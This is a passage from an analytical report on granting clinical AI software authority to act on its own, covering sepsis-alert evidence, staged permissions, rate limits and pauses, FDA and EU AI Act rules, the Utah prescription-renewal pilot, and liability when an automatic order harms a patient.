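The calculation probably overstates the benefit. Patients who wait longer may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the delay may not cause all of the extra deaths. Many patients also don't wait three hours. In the 2021 test, Epic's model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert. Version 2 might do better, since its correct predictions came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first related order, depending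 on the health system.

A hospital can also shorten the wait while still requiring approval. If the first doctor doesn't respond to a drafted antibiotic order within 20 minutes, the order can go to a second doctor. Most sepsis patients then avoid most of the delay, and a doctor can still withhold the drug from many of the 2,000. Automatic treatment is easier to defend where no second doctor is available.

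Safeguards can also cause dangerous delays. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania reported a randomised trial of a computer block on combining warfarin, which prevents clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the two drugs can cause bleeding when taken together. A fixed rule triggered the block, so this trial did not involve AI either. It assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians could override the block only by certifying that the patient needed both drugs, a step Penn Medicine describes as deliberately inconvenient.

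The block changed prescriptions much more often than the alert did. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 blocks, compared with 14% of the 148 alerts in the other group. But four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately got it late, and the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. The researchers considered the delays clinically important, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The main measure counted a block as a success whether it prevented a dangerous prescription or delayed a necessary one. The trial did not establish whether the block prevented any bleeding.

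The ethics board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so clearly better than usual practice that it would be unfair to deny it to anyone. The hospitals later went back to having a pharmacist phone the prescriber. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### Limits, pauses and reversals

Few of the technical controls have been tested in a trial. The table gives a possible setting for each control on the woman's ward and the closest available evidence.

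| Control | Possible setting | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Act only on readings less than 30 minutes old, and cancel a blood test that nobody has drawn within two hours | Apparently no trial |
| Rate limit | No more than 22 automatic orders a night for 100 patients | Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeated alerts |
| Refusal when data are missing | No order without a full set of readings | In use for early scores from Epic's version 2, at the cost of missing some patients |
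| Easy reversal | One action cancels an order and everything that followed from it | Indirect: a block that was hard to override delayed treatment in Strom's trial |
| Fallback to asking | Send the doctor a draft when any other control stops an order | Penn Medicine's hospitals use pharmacist calls, which changed fewer prescriptions than the block |

The rate limit of 22 is based on the earlier sepsis trigger, which fired for 12 patients in 100. If patients trigger it independently, the count would exceed 22 by chance on fewer than one night in 300, so a higher count suggests that something has changed.

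Such a change happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from version 1 of Epic's model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. If orders on the woman's ward rose in the same proportion as the share of patients with alerts, the trigger would go from 12 orders a night to 28, well over the limit.

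The extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But many sepsis protocols assume a bacterial infection, so even a correct alert for a COVID-19 patient could have led to the wrong treatment. The software should therefore switch to asking for approval when it reaches the limit. If it stopped instead, it would give no help on the night when the most patients were ill.

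The University of Michigan turned off its AI sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. This was fairly easy because the nurses could see the problem and the alerts had not started any treatment. Pausing software that places orders takes more work, because staff have to find the orders already in progress, decide which to cancel, and take over the patients whose care depended on the software. In Spokane, staff had to cancel and re-enter the lost orders one by one.

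Hospitals can also monitor incoming data instead of waiting for complaints. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested a program that checks hospital records in 14-day windows. The program detected shifts during the pandemic and when hospitals changed how often they ran certain blood tests, but not when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive version of a heart test. Such a monitor can show that patients or tests have changed, but staff still have to work out whether the software's orders have become unsafe.

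*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends deciding which conditions will pause the software automatically and how staff will work without it, then rehearsing the pause before the software goes live. Rehearsals can reveal that the off switch doesn't stop every part of the system, or that the backup plan relies on someone who doesn't work nights.

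## Who grants the authority and who answers for the result

Before software can start clinical actions, someone in the hospital has to give it the authority to do so. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes granting this authority in stages. At first the software may only detect problems and alert staff. Once it has proved reliable, it may also recommend alternatives. The paper rejects the common assumption that a model with acceptable accuracy should automatically be allowed to do more.

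### From silent trial to delegation

Suppose a hospital wants software to order lactate tests on surgical wards with 100 patients. The software uses the combined rule from the earlier example, which requires two of the listed signs and a model probability of at least 12%. About 11 patients a night meet both conditions.

The hospital starts with a silent trial. Over 60 nights the rule fires 660 times, and doctors later check the records to see how many of these patients had sepsis. If 35% did, the 95% margin of error is:

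1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 660) ≈ 0.036

The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, and somewhat more in practice, because a patient who triggers the rule three nights in a row doesn't count as three separate cases. The doctors also have to look for patients who developed sepsis without triggering the rule, or the hospital won't know how many cases it misses.

In the next stage, confirmed use, the software drafts each order and a doctor signs or rejects it (A2). The hospital records each rejection, the reason for it and how long each order waits. Letting the software send the orders would gain almost nothing if doctors usually sign within five minutes, but the hospital has a good reason to consider delegation if orders wait two hours because the doctor is in the operating theatre.

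The software starts sending orders itself (A3) only after this, at first for one test, on a few wards, at night. The hospital still knows little about rare harms. If none of 660 signed orders caused serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 660, or one in 220. When the count is zero, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This uncertainty is acceptable for a lactate test but not for antibiotics, because the true rate of severe allergic reactions could still be many times the normal one even if 660 doses caused none.

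*ClinGuard* would grant autonomy only if safety checks stop a stable share of actions, staff rarely have to reverse an action, and the software responds on time. It then monitors several measures, including gaps between patient groups, and a "circuit breaker" lowers the software's autonomy when any of them crosses its limit. A fall in the share of stopped actions could mean either that the software has improved or that the safety checks have broken.

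Lowering the software's autonomy and suspending it suit different problems. If orders exceed the nightly limit, the software can return to A2 and draft them for a doctor. If an order reaches the wrong patient, the software should stop, because drafts from the same faulty record would be no safer. Any nurse or doctor on duty should be able to stop it, but only the people who granted the permission should be able to restart it, once they know the cause.

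These stages take months, so a hospital may be tempted to rely on another hospital's results. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of a web book, reports that a sepsis platform found 46% more cases than older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts, in more than 760,000 patient encounters. These figures come from the Cleveland Clinic itself and followed rigorous local testing. More often, according to the chapter, hospitals trust the vendor's accuracy figures and only later discover the gap between those figures and the tool's accuracy at their own site.

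### Scope of practice and safety case

Liu and Liu propose two documents to govern this kind of permission. An automation scope of practice records what the software may do and under what operating conditions. An autonomy safety case links that authority to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks. When a supporting condition fails, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends the action.

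*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how to write a scope of practice. The hospital first divides the work into small tasks, such as summarising a chart or reviewing medication. It assigns each task to one of four tiers based on clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. It then checks for reasons to require more review, such as severe or irreversible harm, conflicting information, or a risk of unequal treatment. Finally, it decides who may act on the output, who supervises, and when a second person must check it.

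Under this method, urgency is a reason for more review. For the woman's lactate test, that can do more harm than good, because more review would mainly delay the test. A hospital using the method would do better to consider urgency together with the harm a mistake could cause.

A safety case is an older idea from engineering: a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. NHS standards in England already require one for health software, both from the manufacturer and from the organisation that deploys it. For the lactate test, the argument might rest on four claims:

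1. *The rule picks suitable patients.* If the hospital values an early test for a patient with sepsis at ten times the harm of a needless one, the acting threshold is 1 / (10 + 1), or about 9%. Patients who only just reach 12% still qualify, provided that the silent trial shows the model's probabilities to be accurate on these wards.
2. *The order reaches the right patient.* The evidence is the number of identity errors during confirmed use.
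3. *Somebody reads each result in time.* The evidence is the delay between result and response, especially on nights when the doctor was in the operating theatre.
4. *Staff can stop the software.* The evidence is a rehearsal at night, with the people who actually work then.

The third claim is probably the hardest to support, because it depends on staffing, which the software can't fix. The case should also state the remaining risks, such as the 12 in 50 patients with sepsis whom the combined rule misses.

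### A permission for the lactate test

The entries below are illustrations, and a real hospital would choose its own.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Order one blood lactate test |
| Degree | A3 for this test only |
| Patients | Adults on the surgical wards, from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. |
| Trigger | Two or more listed signs and a model probability of at least 12%, from readings less than 30 minutes old |
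| Exclusions | A lactate result or open order from the past two hours, a recorded limit on tests, a pause set by staff, or missing data |
| Limits | Two tests per patient and 22 orders per 100 patients each night |
| Notification | The patient's nurse and the ward doctor, with the readings that led to the order |
| At the bedside | The nurse checks the patient's identity, asks for consent and draws the blood |
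| Result | The ward doctor reads it, or a more senior surgeon if the doctor hasn't replied within 20 minutes |
| Lost orders | An alert to the nurse if the laboratory hasn't confirmed within 15 minutes, and to the nurse in charge if there is no result within an hour |
| Signature | The responsible doctor, by 10 a.m. |
| Return to A2 | The nightly limit, an update to the model, or a positive predictive value below 25% in the monthly audit |
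| Suspension | An order for the wrong patient, a lost order, or a decision by any nurse or doctor on duty |
| Granted by | The medical staff, with nursing, pharmacy and laboratory leaders |
| Expiry | Six months, unless the same group renews it |

At two in the morning the woman has three of the listed signs. If the model estimates her probability at 18% and no exclusion applies, the software sends the order. It can't add blood cultures or antibiotics, because this permission doesn't cover them.

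The notification is partly for the nurse's benefit. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, one nurse expected automatic coordination to save a lot of organisational work but still wanted to know what the system had done. A nurse who arrives with a needle also has to be able to tell the patient why the test is needed.

### Acting alone only on clear cases

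Jia and colleagues propose handling each case in one of three ways: the AI decides alone, the clinician decides without seeing any prediction, or the clinician decides with the AI's prediction and its reasons. The hospital chooses among them based on the type of task, the clinical context, the importance of the decision, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians.

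One example is COBIx, a program that classifies samples of bowel tissue. It could report a sample as normal without a pathologist only if it is confident and the doctor who examined the bowel with a camera also saw nothing abnormal. If the two disagree, a pathologist examines the sample. Samples it classifies as abnormal always go to a pathologist, however confident it is. Samples from transplant patients also always go to a pathologist, because these patients can have a condition COBIx has not learned to recognise.

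The camera examination makes this proposal much stronger than a rule based on confidence alone, because a person makes that observation separately and a program's misreading of a tissue slide does not affect it. The surgical ward's equivalent is weaker because the signs and the model's probability come from the same readings. A nurse's confirmation that the woman looks ill would be closer to the camera examination.

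Large-bowel samples make up 10% of a laboratory's tissue requests, and 30% to 40% of them are normal. Even if COBIx reported every normal sample on its own, it would handle only 3% to 4% of the laboratory's requests. Jia and colleagues add that pathologists finish these cases fastest, so COBIx would save an even smaller share of their time, and that trainees would see fewer normal samples to learn from. The proposal is a design without trial results. Two of its authors co-founded the company Histofy, and a third works there.

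The AI could order a lactate test on its own for adults who meet every condition of the permission. It would refer patients with liver disease, which can raise lactate without an infection, to a doctor along with its prediction. It would also refer patients unlike those in its training data, but without a prediction. Jia and colleagues consider image analysis more suitable for delegation than intensive care, where patients vary widely and their treatment needs constant adjustment. Interpreting a ward patient's readings falls somewhere between the two.

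### How much authority to grant

PHTI argues that AI cannot deliver its full value while clinicians approve every step. A clinician who needs two minutes to approve a dose change can approve at most 30 an hour, and better software doesn't raise that limit. The argument is strong where patients greatly outnumber clinicians, as in blood-pressure treatment, PHTI's subject, but weaker for an action that a ward doctor can approve in seconds and would have looked at anyway.

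TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a viewpoint published in JAMA in August 2026 that goes further. It argues that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in tasks that consist of thinking, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skill. If this is right, a doctor who overrules the software will more often be wrong than right, and requiring approval will do harm. But the viewpoint is a forecast, and its co-authors include Neal Khosla, who runs the healthcare company Curai Health, and the investor Vinod Khosla. Ward care also requires someone to examine patients and notice signs such as a hard belly.

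In June 2026, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. The AMA also wants standards for the evidence behind decision-support tools, so that physicians can understand and evaluate what they see. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA will seek legislation requiring AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing and care management to work with a physician-led team.

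The AMA's October 2026 framework for AI agents is more permissive. Kallur reports that its central principle is that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Clinicians define what the AI does and for which patients, examine the evidence and the consequences of failure, decide how much authority and oversight the AI should have, and assign accountability. They revisit the evidence and the AI's authority as experience accumulates.

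The two documents can be reconciled. In August, the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) set out a role for physicians in deciding which responsibilities stay with them and which ones technology can safely support. If physicians wrote the lactate permission and can withdraw it, software that follows it arguably still assists them. But a strict reading of the June policies would rule out A3 for anything that counts as a decision, whatever the evidence, while the October framework would not.

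Many people who accept some automation would still have clinicians confirm most clinical actions. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes letting agents monitor laboratory values, identify missing tests and organise records automatically, with explicit thresholds for what needs a clinician's confirmation. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, argues that a clinician should make the final decision on every diagnosis and treatment. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of 67 systems, found that five of the seven closest to deployment kept a human in the authorisation loop. It found no governance mechanism for two of the eight systems that acted on their own.

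Clinicians' views on delegation seem to depend on the software's design. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), prescribing clinicians rated autonomous prescribing as substantially safer if the software used a well-calibrated estimate of its own uncertainty to decide which cases to refer to them. A majority would not permit autonomous prescribing without this feature. This condition is hard to meet because many models are overconfident.

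The disagreement is narrower for the lactate test than for treatment. A doctor reads the result before anyone gives the woman a drug, so a doctor still makes the decision that can hurt her most. Someone who wants clinicians to confirm most actions could still accept automatic lactate tests.

### What the FDA treats as a medical device

American law treats some advice to clinicians differently from software that acts. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

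- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its clinical decision support guidance, revised in January 2026. A message that suggests a lactate test, shows the woman's readings and cites the guideline could plausibly meet all four. Software that sends the order itself gives no recommendation for a professional to weigh, and nobody reviews the reasons for the order before it goes out.

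Urgent recommendations cause a similar problem even when a person carries them out, because a doctor who has to act at once has no time to examine the basis for one and is likely to follow it. The examples of medical devices in the 2022 version of the guidance therefore included software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts staff. The FDA's distinction between devices and other software does not match the A0 to A4 scale, because an urgent sepsis alert at A1 can be a device.

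Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change does not extend to software that starts clinical actions.

Software that falls outside the exclusion is not automatically illegal, but it may need FDA clearance or approval if it meets the general definition of a device. A simple program that forwards a blood test a doctor has already approved may not meet that definition. It is unclear how the FDA would treat such a program, particularly one a hospital built for itself. Practice has also been looser than the guidance suggests, and the guidance describes the FDA's thinking rather than binding anyone as the statute does. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026),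 hospitals used Epic's sepsis model as decision support without FDA clearance or outside supervision.

A tool can qualify for a billing code and still need FDA clearance before anyone may market or deploy it, according to the National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

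Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. The one area where it requires two people to verify a result before anyone acts on it is the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features. The drafters evidently could have required confirmation in medicine but did not. An A3 lactate order could therefore comply if staff can see it, cancel it and stop the software. An A2 system might not comply if doctors have no practical way to judge the drafts they sign.

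Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26. According to Cognizant's summary, a hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Assigning oversight to a junior doctor who can't switch the software off would not meet the oversight requirement.

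None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The second group probably includes most software that would start treatment. European medical-device law still applies in the meantime.

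### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah seems to have gone further than American hospitals. A state pilot lets an AI agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians review the output for the first 250 patients, the agent refers complex cases to clinicians, patients must know they are dealing with AI, and Doctronic may not use their data for other purposes.

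After the first 250 patients, a routine renewal is A3. If the physicians find no serious errors among those patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 in 250, or 1.2%. That rate may be tolerable for a blood-pressure tablet the patient has taken for years, but less so for a drug that needs regular blood tests.

The pilot was under way in March 2026, with no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. No public account of its results seems to have appeared since then, so the pilot shows that a state is willing to grant the authority but offers very little evidence on whether it should. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system.

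A prescription renewal is in some ways easier to delegate than the woman's lactate test, because a clinician has already chosen the drug for this patient. But a nurse sees the woman in hospital before anything happens to her, while a patient who renews at home may see nobody. Doctors also often use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check their other health problems.

Utah's arrangement applies only within the state. *The Clinician's Veto* describes a proposed federal law, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, that would let AI qualify as a legally recognised prescriber. The bill would not settle who pays when a prescription does harm.

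### When an automatic order harms a patient

Suppose the software orders the woman's lactate test at two o'clock under the sample permission. The result comes back at a quarter to three as 4.1 mmol/L, well above normal. The alert goes to the ward doctor's phone, which is in a locker outside the operating theatre, and the message to the senior surgeon never goes out. Nobody reads the result until seven. By then she is in shock, and she dies two days later.

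In England and most American states, a patient suing for negligence has to show that somebody owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and thereby caused the harm. In this case the order was correct, so the claim would concern what followed it.

The doctors who signed the protocol had to take reasonable care in approving it. Approving a protocol with a known error rate is not negligent in itself, since every test has one. It could be negligent if they ignored the silent trial or left out an obvious exclusion. But they may never have met the woman, and a court could doubt that each of them owed her a personal duty. A claim against the hospital is likely to be simpler.

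The ward doctor did not order the test or know about it. Blaming that doctor would be unfair unless the permission required someone to keep the phone during an operation and the doctor knew this. If the doctor had seen the result and ignored it, ordinary standards would apply. A nurse who saw the woman getting worse would also have had to act, regardless of what the software did.

Another doctor signs the order at ten, under the permission. That signature can't have caused a delay that ended at seven, but it may matter for what happens afterwards, because from then on the doctor can hardly deny knowing about the test.

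The hospital is the most exposed to liability. It chose the software, decided who should get the alerts and set the night staffing. It is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and many courts also hold that hospitals have their own duty to run safe systems. American hospitals often rely on doctors they don't employ, which complicates claims over a doctor's negligence but not claims that the hospital's own systems were unsafe.

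The developer may be liable if the product was defective, for example if a software fault stopped the second message. American courts disagree on whether software alone counts as a product. Developers of medical products have traditionally argued that a trained clinician stood between them and the patient. That defence is weaker at A3, where no clinician decides on the order, though the developer can point to the hospital's protocol instead. FDA approval can also help the developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the agency's most rigorous form of approval blocks many claims under state law.

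Small changes in the facts would shift the responsibility:

| Cause of the harm | Probably most exposed |
|---|---|
| The protocol left out an exclusion that guidelines require | The hospital, and possibly the doctors who approved it |
| The alert went to a phone that nobody was carrying | The hospital |
| A doctor read the result and did nothing | The doctor, and the hospital as employer |
| An unannounced update changed the model's scores | The developer |
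| The developer announced the update and the hospital didn't test it | The hospital, perhaps with the developer |

Europe has clearer rules on product liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect if the developer withholds relevant evidence. A hospital that substantially modifies the software may count as the manufacturer.

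Under the AMA's October framework, accountability should follow each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that test, the ward doctor has the weakest connection to the woman's death. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA went further in November 2026, when it said it would seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, and that make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable for defective products. This is a doctors' association's position, not law, and it offers little help in the woman's case if the software worked as the hospital had configured it.

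Jia and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs all the blame for harm that an AI system largely caused. They expect fewer liability sinks when the AI acts alone, because no clinician has to vouch for an output without being able to evaluate it. However, the clinicians who audit the AI's cases could become liability sinks instead. In *The Clinician's Veto*, respondents assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals, but clinicians accepted more of it if the software had referred the case to them. These are opinions about what is fair, and courts don't have to follow them.

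It is settled law that clinicians must take reasonable care in what they do themselves, that hospitals can be liable for negligent systems, and that a program can't hold a medical licence or pay damages. The law is much less clear on what a reasonable hospital must do before it grants A3, or how a court would divide the blame among four parties who each made a small mistake. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks don't define how oversight should increase with autonomy. There seems to be no published court decision about a patient harmed by a hospital order that a model placed on its own. In Europe, a World Health Organization survey cited by Becker's Hospital Review found that only four countries had liability standards for AI errors.

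A contract between the hospital and the developer can set out how they will divide the cost if an update fails or an alert doesn't reach its recipient, but it doesn't usually stop a patient from suing either of them. Both will also need a record of the model's version, its inputs, its output and every alert it sent, because without one nobody can establish what caused the harm. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short, since patients often have two or three years to bring a claim.
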